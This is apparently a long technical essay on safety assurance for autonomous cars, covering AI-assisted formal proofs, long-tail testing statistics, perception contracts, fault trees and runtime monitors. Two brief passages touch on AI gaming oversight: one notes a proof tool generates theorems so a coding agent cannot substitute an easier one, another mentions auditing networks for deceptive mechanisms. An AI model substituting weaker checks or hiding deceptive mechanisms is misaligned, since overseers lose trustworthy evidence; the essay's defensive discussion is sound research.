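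AI has since greatly reduced this kind of labour in mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents running the company's Claude model produced a computer-checked proof of 13 million lines in 11 days. People had expected this to take years. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a mathematician with a five-year grant for the same task thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

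A proof checker verifies every step, so people can trust the result without reading 13 million lines. They still have to check that the theorem and its definitions mean what they should. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement fits on one line and mathematicians have agreed for centuries on what it means.

The agents also had a published proof to follow, which new software usually lacks. The evidence from software is thinner, but it also suggests that agents can reduce the human work of proving. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* (2026) describes a blockchain program in which every accepted transaction must be able to pay its fees. Proving this property took engineers four person-weeks in July 2025. The company now guesses that AI agents could do over 95% of the work, bringing the human time below one week. The proof covers a model of the program,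 so the company also needs evidence that the running code matches the model.

AI can write the verification tools too. The runner-up in the 2026 neural-network contest was a program called vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months using Anthropic's coding agent. It scored 2,279 points in the main track, against the winner's 2,344, and gave no incorrect answers, while the winner gave one.

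When proofs take less work, it also becomes practical to use more detailed models. The 2009 proof of seL4 assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code were correct. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) presents a framework for verifying a small operating-system kernel, xv6, with the help of AI agents. Its model of the computer includes interrupts, address translation and power failures, so it covers many details that earlier proofs had to assume. This is an advance on the modelling problem, but it was possible because the processor's instruction set already had a precise formal description.

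Public roads have no such description. Sifakis and Harel's case against whole-system proof depends largely on this difficulty. They point to ambiguous sensor data, only partly observable surroundings, and large numbers of agents that come and go. Writing proofs faster removes none of these problems, although it weakens the argument that a system has too much code to verify.

Specifying what the car should do can also be hard. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, note that a car may need to drive briefly on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. A proof that it never crosses the centre line would then guarantee the wrong behaviour. They also found that nobody could yet turn the written safety standards into specifications that a tool could check. AI models can help by drafting specifications and pointing out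 missing assumptions. But a proof checker will accept a correct proof of a badly chosen property, so someone still has to compare each draft with what people want from the car.

The environment model needs its own evidence. For the braking proof, an engineer has to find out how much grip the tyres have on wet asphalt, worn asphalt and leaves, and how often the car will drive on each. If the figure in the proof changes from 8 to 5, an AI agent can redo the proof in minutes, but someone has to obtain the new figure by measuring it on a real road.

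## What do learned components and open environments add?

The braking proof failed on a wet road because one number in it was wrong, and an engineer could correct that number by measuring the road. A neural network that has to find pedestrians in camera images poses a harder problem, because nobody can write down exactly what it should compute.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the checking of conventional software into three tasks: showing that the specification captures the requirements, that the code meets the specification, and that any code beyond what the requirements specify does no harm. For example, a programmer who needs only a sine function may install a whole mathematics library, and someone has to check that the rest is harmless. These tasks depend on written requirements and a design that people can read. In *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, Rushby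 points out that machine learning provides only training data.

### No definition of a pedestrian

Suppose a carmaker requires the camera network to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres. Before a tool could check this requirement, an engineer would have to specify which possible images contain a pedestrian. People can judge almost any single image, but no one has found a rule that reproduces their judgements. Engineers use labelled examples instead, so every mislabelled image is a small error in the definition. Bloomfield and Rushby add that training sets are so large that another AI system often labels them.

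Even when a network labels every object correctly, the right response can depend on how the objects relate to each other. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares two scenes that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In one, a pedestrian is resting a hand on an ordinary sign, so the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and drive on. In the other, a construction worker is holding the sign, so the car should wait until the worker turns it to show "slow". Any reasonable training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain enough examples of both scenes for a network to learn the difference.

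Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what they have specified. Human drivers close this gap without much thought. In an example from *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024), someone who sets out to drive from York to London fills in the necessary details on the way. In a driverless car, the machine has to make those decisions. Koopman (2024) lists other tasks it must handle without a human driver, including coping with surprises, keeping to the operating limits and interpreting traffic rules sensibly. Stopping is not always safe, because a car that immobilises itself to avoid a crash can get in the way of emergency vehicles (Koopman and Widen, 2024).

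### Weights without reasons

Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns an image into an output. An engineer can print out every weight and still not know why the network reported a pedestrian. The braking controller, by contrast, has a line of code that compares the distance with the danger threshold, and a reviewer can trace that line back to a requirement and notice if a case is missing. If the network fails to handle people in wheelchairs, a reviewer can't find that gap by reading the weights. Without a readable design, an assessor also loses the usual reason to believe strongly, before testing, that the system has no dangerous fault, and must rely almost entirely on test results.

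Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its developers had apparently not trained it on scenes with rain or construction zones, where such clothing is common. Engineers can't see a gap like this in the code, so they tend to find it only when the system fails.

### When the road differs from the test data

A network's accuracy on a test set is an average over that set. Suppose, using invented figures, that a network misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in dry weather and 1 in 50 in rain. If 2% of the pedestrians in the test images are in the rain, its overall miss rate is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.02, or about 0.14%. In a city where 30% of pedestrians are in the rain, it misses 0.67% of them, nearly five times the test-set rate.

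An engineer can correct for this by reweighting the results, because the test set included rain and someone recorded which images showed it. Reweighting can't estimate performance in snow if the test set has no snow. Conditions between the familiar ones can also be missing, such as Koopman's example of a road still damp after rain. A network trained only on dry and wet roads might treat it as either.

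### A stable answer can still be wrong

A proof may not remove this dependence on test data. For vision networks, verifiers usually prove robustness, meaning that small changes to the input do not change the output. A network *f* is robust at an image *x* if *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every image *x*′ each pixel of which differs from the corresponding pixel of *x* by at most some small amount.

This definition compares the network's outputs only with each other, whereas accuracy depends on what is really in front of the camera. For example, a network that outputs "empty road" for every image is perfectly robust under this definition but misses every pedestrian.

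Engineers can start from a photograph that the network labels correctly, but the proof shows only that the network also labels slight variations of that photograph correctly. The proof for one video frame may not even cover the next frame. When a pedestrian takes a step, the pixels at the edge of her coat may change from dark to light, which is far more than the 2/255 change covered by the proofs described earlier.

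A lack of robustness is still a hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby cite small stickers that make an image classifier misread a traffic sign. They nevertheless conclude that robustness is the wrong target, because a car needs accurate perception. Accurate perception also depends on combining sensor data well, which a self-driving Uber failed to do before it killed a pedestrian in 2018.

### Fixing failures when most of them are new

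Developers can also look for missing conditions by test-driving the car, recording every unsafe surprise and fixing its cause. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, uses two hypothetical cases to show why this may not work. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, so its developers see about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles of testing.

In the favourable case there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once in 100 million miles. Each kind turns up about ten times during the test, and with luck the developers fix them all. In the unfavourable case there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once in 100 billion miles. The developers see only about 1% of them. After they fix those, the car still meets an unsafe surprise every 1.01 million miles.

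The same calculation works for other distances. If a kind of surprise occurs on average once in *m* miles, the chance that it stays unseen over *N* miles is exp(−*N*/*m*), and that is also the fraction of the original risk that remains:

| Test miles, with every observed surprise fixed | Miles between surprises afterwards: 100 kinds | Miles between surprises afterwards: 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
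| None | 1 million | 1 million |
| 100 million | 2.7 million | 1.001 million |
| 1 billion | 22 billion | 1.01 million |
| 100 billion | Effectively no surprises left | 2.7 million |

With 100,000 kinds, merely halving the risk would take 69 billion miles, or about 340 years at Waymo's recent pace.

A distribution has a heavy tail when rare events together make up a large share of the total. Whether real roads are like this is an empirical question, and Koopman's 2018 slide put a question mark after the phrase. A company could roughly gauge this by counting repeats in its own incident log. With 100 kinds of surprise, nearly every surprise in the log is a repeat, but with 100,000 kinds, only about 5 in 1,000 are. I. J. Good published a formula in 1953, crediting the idea to Turing, that estimates the rate of surprises of kinds not yet seen as roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once,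 divided by the miles driven. In the unfavourable case that is about 990 per billion miles, which matches the table. The estimate depends on someone deciding when two incidents are of the same kind.

Koopman assumes that each fix removes only the kind of surprise that the developers saw, but a fix to a learned component can remove others too. A network trained on a ladder lying in the road may also cope with a length of pipe. If every fix also cured 99 kinds that nobody had seen yet, the billion-mile test would raise the distance between surprises to 2.7 million miles instead of 1.01 million. *Diagnosing the long tail*, from the self-driving developer Mobileye, takes the optimistic side and describes how the company turns rare cases into targeted training. Waymo's 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes also shows that a car can be much safer than human drivers in the more common kinds of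 serious crash, even if there is a heavy tail. Koopman's argument has more force when the target is stricter.

The arithmetic also assumes that every fix works. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo found a software problem that could make its cars slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on. The company updated the software on 17 November 2025 and believed the cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. But Education Week (2026) reports that Waymo's cars kept passing stopped buses in Austin after the update and a formal recall in December.

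At least one of the later cases is weak evidence against the update. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo passed a bus that was loading students on 12 January 2026. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, classes it as an incident that a remote assistant triggered, after a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants for situations that the software can't handle. The assistants can help only if the software detects such a situation, and Koopman warns that learned components tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

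A successful fix can undermine older evidence. Retraining a network on school buses adjusts weights the network may also use to recognise cyclists, so the developers have to test cyclist recognition again. They can replay recorded journeys through the new version, but the road users in a recording won't react to anything the new version does differently.

### Hazards without a fault

Conventional safety standards for cars deal mainly with faults. Under ISO 26262, engineers model the system, work out what happens when each part fails, and design around the dangerous cases. Burton and McDermid explain that this leaves out hazards that arise when every part is working but a scene exposes a limitation of the sensors or the network. A newer standard, ISO 21448, calls such scenes triggering conditions. Developers have to find as many as they can and then argue that the remaining unknown ones are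 sufficiently unlikely to cause harm. In Koopman's unfavourable case, the unknown ones would still cause a surprise every 1.01 million miles. ISO 21448 gives no guidance on how to decide what rate is low enough.

Burton and McDermid distinguish uncertainty about what the car should do, about how its components will perform, and about whether the safety argument is complete and valid. These uncertainties add up. Without an exact definition of a pedestrian, for example, nobody can tell whether the test set covers every sort of pedestrian, so a good test result supports a weaker claim. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse the causes of this uncertainty and propose extensions to conventional methods. They expect the extensions together to go only some way towards the level of integrity that conventional safety-critical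 systems achieve.

Leahy and colleagues, writing for a working group of the engineering society IEEE, trace the difficulty to uncertainty about the environment and to the legal, ethical and social context in which the system acts. They call for research on requirements, on operating limits, on verifying planning and diagnostic software, and on connecting claims at different levels of detail. A rule such as "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away" involves sensor signals, a decision and a physical movement. Engineers may be able to verify each of these separately, but carrying a result from one to the next is much harder.

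A monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but it can't determine whether the car should brake earlier, stop altogether or keep to less hazardous conditions. Leahy and colleagues also want methods that can distinguish a car that has left its operating domain from one whose internal model of that domain is wrong.

### Whether to trust the learned component

Bloomfield and Rushby consider it currently infeasible to understand learned components well enough, so they recommend trusting these components as little as possible and surrounding them with simpler ones that engineers can check. They call this the dependability perspective. They contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, in which engineers seek assurance in the learned component itself through careful training, built-in safeguards and automated examination.

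They don't think the dependability perspective alone is enough for a driverless car. A component that checks the car's behaviour also needs the positions of other road users, and often only a learned component can provide them. So the practical disagreement is about how far a safety argument should rely on evidence about that learned component.

Supporters of the trustworthiness perspective have published detailed procedures for producing that evidence, such as AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems). *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes a safety argument in this style for the object detector of an automated parking system. The argument covers the suitability of the data, the design and training of the network, and the test results. Such evidence partly makes up for the missing specification. An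 engineer who can't define a pedestrian can still require that the training data include a certain number of pedestrians in rain, at night and at each range of distances.

Requirements like these are only as good as the list of conditions behind them. Even with a good list, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, no strong method guarantees that a network that works on its training examples will work on all similar ones. They consider such work good practice but not an adequate basis for a safety claim.

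A related approach identifies when a network can be trusted, without explaining how it works. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) presents a monitor that gives readable explanations of how operating conditions affect a perception component. The researchers used real driving data to identify conditions in which the component performed reliably, and built these into a safety argument. This is useful evidence for narrowing the operating domain, but it provides little information about conditions missing from the data.

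### What interpretability can support so far

Interpretability researchers try to explain why a network produces its outputs. A complete explanation would give reviewers something like a design to inspect, and so restore the kind of argument that works for aircraft software. In June 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby judged that these researchers had made progress in linking groups of artificial neurons to concepts, but were still some way from the understanding that assurance requires.

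The evidence since then mostly supports that judgement. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, much of it on language models. They warn that this research can create false confidence. If researchers examine 30% of a network's computations and find no dangerous mechanism, the other 70% may still contain one.

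Careful explanations of how a network works can also turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a series of studies of networks trained on group operations, a generalised form of arithmetic. One team explained in 2023 how the networks worked, another argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed an alternative, and a third showed in 2025 that both accounts were incomplete. A network that interprets street scenes is far larger than these small networks, and its task, unlike theirs, has no exact definition.

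Some leading tools have also done poorly against simpler methods. Sparse autoencoders break a network's internal activity into features that people can try to name. Wu, Arora and colleagues reported in *AxBench* (2025) that simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering language models. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that current tools for reading a network's internals gave automated auditing agents no clear advantage over studying its behaviour.

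An explanation can also be plausible but irrelevant to the system's behavior. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) gives the example of a driving network in which the concept "passenger pickup" becomes active but has no effect on what the car does. The paper argues that explanations used for certification must isolate what each concept contributes to the output. It presents a training method for this and tests it on driving and aircraft control. For the braking car, such a method could help show that a "pedestrian" concept causes the braking. Engineers would still need other evidence that the concept becomes active whenever a pedestrian is present.

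At present, interpretability is better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If an engineer discovers that patches of yellow push a network towards answering "road sign", she can photograph people in yellow raincoats and check whether the network misses them. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because its value depends on how much of the network it covered. Barez and colleagues recommend stating the coverage in the claim, for example that researchers found no deceptive mechanism among the connections with the top 10% of influence scores. A safety argument could use such a claim, but only alongside other evidence about the remaining 90% of connections.

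## How is an assertion about one component stated and supported?

Engineers can write a component assertion as a contract, with an assumption A about the component's surroundings and a guarantee G about the component itself. They test the contract on a run, which is a record of the car and its surroundings at each time step. The run satisfies the contract if A ⇒ G, so it breaks the contract only when A is true and G is false.

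Suppose the radar's manufacturer guarantees an error of at most 1 metre when the vehicle ahead is at least 1.5 metres wide. If the radar reports 60 metres for a lorry 30 metres ahead, the run breaks the contract. The same reading for a motorcycle at that distance satisfies the contract, because the motorcycle is narrower than 1.5 metres and so the assumption is false. The second error is just as dangerous, but the carmaker, not the radar's manufacturer, has to deal with it.

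Contracts for the braking car could look like this:

| Component | Assumption A | Guarantee G |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | The vehicle ahead is at least 1.5 metres wide | The reading is within 1 metre of the true distance |
| Fusion step | At least two of the three readings are within 1 metre of the true distance | The median is within 1 metre of the true distance |
| Controller | None | Whenever the estimated distance is at or below the danger threshold for the current speed, the output is full braking |
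| Brakes | The controller orders full braking and the road is dry | The car slows by at least 8 metres per second every second |

The controller's contract has no assumption, so the controller must give the right output for every possible input, including absurd ones. The word "whenever" lets the guarantee cover every time step of a run. Vin and colleagues express this by writing their contracts in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic.

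Contracts also let specialists divide up the work. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), of the Norwegian certification company DNV, recommend in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* that each component have its own module of the safety argument. The component's assumptions are the module's premises, and its guarantee is the conclusion. A brake specialist can fill in the module for the brakes without learning contract theory. The module must also include a justification of its method, such as an explanation of why a test track is similar enough to the roads the car will use.

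A contract holds whenever its assumption is false, whatever the component does. The laser's contract assumes clear air, so in a place where it rains or snows on 99% of drives, the contract holds on at least 99% of drives even if the laser is broken. Engineers therefore also need to know how often the assumption holds, and how often the guarantee holds when the assumption does.

### Probability and confidence

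Few physical components meet their guarantees every time, so the assertion usually states only that the contract holds with probability at least *p*, at confidence *c*. The probability is the share of runs that satisfy the contract when the runs follow the operational profile. The confidence describes the method that produced *p*. If engineers repeated the procedure many times, at least a fraction *c* of the resulting lower bounds would be correct.

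Vin and colleagues accept three kinds of support for an assertion about one component: a proof, a set of tests, or a figure that the engineers assume.

A proof gives *p* = 1 at any confidence, and the fusion step has a short proof. The median of three readings can't be larger than both of any two of them, because it would then be the largest of the three. It can't be smaller than both, because it would then be the smallest. It therefore lies between any two of the readings or equals one of the two. If two readings are within 1 metre of the true distance, so is every value between them, and so is the median.

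Vin and colleagues check such proofs with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Their tool can translate only simple components that use arithmetic and have no loops. It can handle the median and the rule that orders full braking, but not a camera network. Writing the proofs for the braking car by hand took them a long time, but Anthropic's coding agent wrote the proofs for a similarly complex drone example in a few minutes. The tool generates each theorem directly from the contract, so an agent can't substitute an easier one.

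Testing works for any component that engineers can run. The reasoning is the same as for failure-free driving. If a contract holds on all *n* randomly chosen runs, the lower bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of that result, *p*ⁿ, falls to 1 − *c*:

*p* = (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*)

If a component passes all 1,000 tests, the lower bound on its success rate at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.993. Its failure rate could still be as high as about 7 in 1,000 runs.

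If some tests fail, engineers can use the Clopper-Pearson bound (1934). It is the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer is 1 − *c*. With no failures, it reduces to the formula above.

| Tests | Failures | Lower bound on *p* at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.933 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.993 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.991 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.984 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.9993 |

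The bound is valid only if the runs are independent draws from the operational profile. A thousand repetitions of one sunny scene show little more than a single run. The testers must also fix the number of tests in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the results look good will overestimate the component's reliability. When the tests are simulations, the bound applies to the simulated component.

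The third kind of support is a figure that the engineers accept without testing, typically from a supplier's specification. In the braking example, the sensor guarantees and the 99% figure for the brakes are of this kind. The tool assumes that a sound procedure produced each figure, so it cannot catch a supplier's mistake. However, it prints the finished argument as a tree that shows which conclusions depend on which assumptions. A reviewer can then ask for the supplier's test records, without which the specification provides no evidence for the figure.

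### From a system target to a component requirement

None of this determines how high *p* needs to be. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, work out the required value by starting from the whole system. Their main example is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines and power cables.

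The first step is a hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry. A team goes through each flow of material or data in the system and asks what would happen if it deviated in some standard way, such as arriving too late or having the wrong value. In the underwater vehicle, one flow runs from object detection to path planning. A misclassified object could produce a wrong value there, which could cause a collision or a failed inspection. Possible remedies include setting a minimum reliability for the classifier and keeping a larger safe distance when its classification is uncertain.

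The team then arranges these chains of events into a fault tree. The top event is the accident or loss the designers want to prevent, and the lowest events are failures of individual components. An OR gate joins events that can each cause the event above, so adding their probabilities gives an upper limit on the probability of that event. An AND gate joins events that must happen together to cause the event above, so for two events, the team multiplies the probability of the first by the probability of the second given the first.

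Suppose, again with invented figures, that regulators accept the braking car failing to brake in time in 1 of every 10,000 emergencies. The designers allot half of this, 0.00005, to wrong distance estimates in snow, and the rest to everything else. Snow is falling in 1% of emergencies, and the designers assume that the laser is always wrong in snow. In the worst case, one more wrong sensor makes the median wrong. The chance that the radar or the camera is wrong in snow can then be at most 0.00005/0.01, or 5 in 1,000. If the designers allot 1 in 1,000 to the radar, 4 in 1,000 remain for the camera.

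At 99.9% confidence, the camera would need 1,724 tests in snow without an error, while testing the whole car against the original target would take about 69,000 emergencies without a failure. However, the other branches of the tree also need their own evidence.

The camera's requirement depends on the weather. In a city where it is snowing in 3% of emergencies, the same calculation allows the camera only 1 error in 1,500, and the number of tests rises to about 10,000. A fault tree that omits a cause of failure also makes every requirement too lenient. Dong and colleagues include a claim that the fault-tree analysis is sufficient, but they leave the argument for it to others.

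The top-level safety target also needs a basis. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and British regulators ask for risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. For the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues suggest matching the safety of human divers and remote operators. They don't set a numerical target, and they warn that there may be too few records of how safely people do this work.

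### Estimating how often a classifier is wrong

Once a classifier has a requirement, someone has to estimate its error rate in use. An earlier calculation did this for pedestrians in dry weather and rain, by weighting the error rate in each condition by how often the condition occurs. Dong and colleagues do the same with thousands of small regions of the input space, which they call cells:

1. They divide the input space into cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. To choose the size, they measure how close together two examples with different labels can be.
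2. They estimate the probability *w*ᵢ that the next input falls in cell *i*. To do this, they place a small bump of probability on each example in a dataset that represents real use, and add up the bumps.
3. They run the classifier on random inputs within each cell and record the fraction *λ*ᵢ that it gets wrong.
4. They combine the cells into an overall misclassification rate, *λ* = Σ *w*ᵢ*λ*ᵢ, and calculate how uncertain the result is.

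They first try this on a toy problem, in which each input is a point in a square and the classifier assigns it one of two labels. With 62,500 cells, the estimated misclassification rate is 0.49%, whereas a plain average over the cells would give 0.30%. The estimate is higher because it weights each cell by how common its inputs are, and the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two labels, where inputs are most common.

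One reason to doubt the 0.49% is that the classifier got 1.8% wrong on the ordinary test set. The two figures should be close if that set represents real use. The gap may come from how the method treats cells that contain no labelled example. It takes the classifier's own majority answer as the correct label, so a cell in which the classifier is always wrong counts as having no errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption where a classifier performs very badly.

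The published upper limit also seems too low. At 97.5% confidence it is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The paper's formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, but the published limit matches the estimate plus 1.96 times the figure listed as the variance. If that figure is a variance, the limit should be about 0.9%.

The method is much harder to apply to camera images because each image from the underwater vehicle contains 196,608 values, which would produce far too many cells to list. Dong and colleagues therefore train a second network to compress each image to 8 numbers. They estimate the operational profile in that smaller space and test a random sample of small regions around reconstructed images.

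The study compares two versions of the vehicle's object detector, one with ordinary training and one trained on images deliberately altered to mislead it. The second version had a lower estimated misclassification rate, but its average precision, a standard score for detectors, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 on the test images, and from 0.91 to 0.71 for the docking cage. In a similar study with a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make a detector less reliable overall.

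Dong and colleagues list several remaining difficulties. Engineers have to learn the operational profile of a huge input space from relatively little data, correctly label unlabelled inputs, and detect errors that are rare within each region. The training data may also not reflect real use, because developers often collect similar numbers of examples of each object however common it is. They expect some of this to be easier for driverless cars, which have recorded millions of miles of driving. Their method also covers only the object's label, not its location or how quickly the detector finds it.

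### How much perception error the controller can tolerate

For the braking car, the distance estimate matters more than the label, and some distance errors matter more than others. In the earlier calculation, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needed 29 metres for stopping, delay and the remaining gap, and the danger threshold was 30 metres. If the vehicle ahead is 29 metres away, an estimate of 32 metres is dangerous because the car will brake too late. If the vehicle is 80 metres away, an estimate of 60 metres has the same effect on emergency braking as an estimate of 200.

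Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to the perception component in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*. A perception contract specifies which estimates are acceptable for each true state of the world. An estimate is acceptable only if the controller, acting on it, preserves the invariant that proves the system safe. For the braking car at 20 metres per second, the contract could require an estimate of 30 metres or less whenever the true distance is 29 metres or less. This contract allows an estimate of 5 metres on an empty road, so the carmaker would need another one to limit unnecessary braking.

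Engineers first prove that the system is safe if perception always meets the contract. This proof does not require them to define a pedestrian or a lane in terms of pixels. They then have to show that perception does meet the contract. Astorga and colleagues rely on testing for this part, because a proof would require such a definition.

For a more complicated controller, the contract is hard to write by hand. Astorga and colleagues start with images for which they know the true state, and run the network on each to get an estimate. A learning program generates a rule that accepts all the safe estimates. A solver then searches for an estimate that the rule accepts but would make the controller break the invariant. If it finds one, the learning program generates a new rule with that estimate marked as unacceptable.

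They applied this to a simulated electric car that keeps to its lane and to a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. The car can tolerate larger errors in the middle of the lane than at the edge. But their first invariant required the car to keep moving towards the centre line, and close to that line even a tiny error could violate it. They had to relax the invariant there before they could find a contract. They also found that the car was unsafe when near the edge and pointing outwards, because the network often failed in that position.

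The resulting contracts fitted new test images well, but some lack a complete proof. When the solver returned only false counterexamples, the researchers counted the contract as safe.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, use a similar method to find the conditions in which a system is safe. Their main example is a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. They learn how large the camera's errors are across a range of lighting conditions, and check whether the aircraft would stay in a safe corridor for every error of that size. If it might not, they remove the worst conditions and repeat the process.

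The method showed that low sun could make the runway too bright for the network even when the general light level was normal. All 30 simulated landings in lighting that the method accepted stayed in the corridor, while 8 of the 10 in lighting that it rejected left the corridor.

The proof assumes that every estimate meets the contract, but Li and colleagues aimed for only 90% of estimates to meet it, and 92.4% of their samples did. In one of the 30 landings, the aircraft left the region the proof predicted but stayed within the corridor. By the formula for tests without failure, 30 good landings support a success rate of only about 90% or higher at 95% confidence. The result also depends on conditions in service matching those in which Li and colleagues collected the data.

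Later work uses perception contracts in other ways. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, look for the conditions in which a vision-based system remains stable. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) works in the other direction, from an estimate to its possible error, so that the controller can allow for that error at run time. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses the contracts to infer how uncertain the true state is, then uses that uncertainty to correct the estimates.

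### Checking assertions during operation

The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) argues that work done before release is often not enough to make learned perception safe, and that systems also need monitors while they run. A monitor's designers have to decide what it should check.

Rushby and Shankar, in *Assurance for Complex Systems*, propose checking the assertions in the safety argument. They expect little benefit from checking in flight that software meets its requirements, because aviation standards already require strong evidence of this. They think the problems are in the requirements.

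In 2005, an Airbus A340 lost power in two engines near the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one judged healthier was supposed to take control. Both had faults, and the one in control could not send its commands. The backup stayed off because the computers had not reported that both had failed. A monitor could have checked an assertion about the fuel itself, such as that no engine's tank runs low while other tanks still have fuel. That assertion would have become false whatever the computers reported about their health.

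For learned components, Daniel Kang and colleagues proposed model assertions in 2020, which are small programs that check a model's inputs and outputs for signs of a mistake. For example, if a car in a video disappears for one frame and then returns, the model has probably made a detection error. In the braking example, a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 20 metres per second gets 2 metres closer every tenth of a second, so a sudden drop in the estimated distance from 50 metres to 10 must be wrong.

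Such checks can find errors that the model makes with high confidence, which a check on the model's uncertainty would miss. Kang and colleagues also used the flagged cases to choose training data, which reduced labelling costs by up to 40%. In 2022 they introduced a system that learns from existing data which values are likely, such as a speed of 30 miles per hour rather than 300. It found errors in driving data with up to twice the precision of the hand-written checks.

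A perception contract can also be used to check estimates, but only where something else measures the true state, such as extra position sensors on a test vehicle. The check can then reveal problems even when a drive is uneventful. For example, a car may drive safely on a dry road at low speed despite a poor estimate. Because the contract also covers other speeds and road conditions, the check can show that the estimate would have been dangerous on a wet road.

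The system still needs a safe way to respond when a check fails, and an output that passes may still be wrong. For example, a network that misses a pedestrian in every frame is consistent, so it will pass a check for flickering. Two sensors can also agree because the same spray of water caused the same error in both.

The more errors the check catches, the more reassuring a pass should be. Suppose a camera is wrong in 1 of every 1,000 frames, and the check catches 80% of those errors. After a pass, the chance of an error is about 1 in 5,000. If the dangerous errors are mostly consistent ones that the check can't detect, the chance stays close to 1 in 1,000. The 80% figure needs evidence too, and engineers can measure it only on errors they have found some other way.

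## How do component assertions combine into a system claim?

After engineers have supported every contract for the braking car, they still have to derive the system claim, for example that the car always stays at least 2 metres behind the vehicle ahead. They do this by following the signal from the sensors to the controller and then to the brakes.

### From the sensors to the gap

Where one component feeds another, the first component's guarantee has to make the second one's assumption true. Engineers call this discharging the assumption.

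| Assumption | What discharges it |
|---|---|
| Fusion step: at least two of the three readings are within 1 metre of the true distance | The radar and laser guarantees, when the vehicle ahead is at least 1.5 metres wide and the air is clear |
| Brakes: the controller orders full braking | The controller's guarantee, once the estimated distance reaches the danger threshold |
| Brakes: the road is dry | Nothing in the car |

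The three remaining conditions are a wide enough vehicle, clear air and a dry road. No component can bring them about, so they become assumptions of the system claim.

The chain so far shows only that the car slows down. The last step uses the earlier stopping calculation to turn this into a claim about the gap. That calculation gave a danger threshold of 30 metres for a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 20 metres per second. With a sensor error of at most 1 metre, the car has at least 29 metres left when the controller orders full braking, so it stops with at least 2 metres to spare.

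This step also assumes that the gap started above the threshold. If the car comes round a bend at 20 metres per second and a stationary van is 15 metres ahead, the car will hit the van even if every contract holds. Vin and colleagues assume that their car starts at rest, more than a set distance from the vehicle ahead, and that neither vehicle exceeds 5.4 metres per second, or about 12 miles per hour.

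### Composition and refinement

Contract theory turns this kind of reasoning into rules that a computer can apply. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives compact definitions. Each guarantee *G* first takes the form "if the assumption holds, then the component does its job". The composition of two contracts is then a new contract with

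*G* = *G*₁ ∧ *G*₂

*A* = (*A*₁ ∧ *A*₂) ∨ ¬(*G*₁ ∧ *G*₂)

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The new guarantee is that both components keep their contracts. The new assumption holds if both original assumptions hold, or if a component has broken its contract.

The second half of that assumption lets one component discharge another's assumption. When there is a wide vehicle ahead and the air is clear, if the radar and laser both satisfy their contracts, two readings are accurate, so the fusion step's assumption holds. If either sensor violates its contract, the second half of the combined assumption is true. The combined assumption is therefore true in both cases, so engineers can use the combined contract whenever the vehicle is wide and the air is clear, without a separate assumption about the readings.

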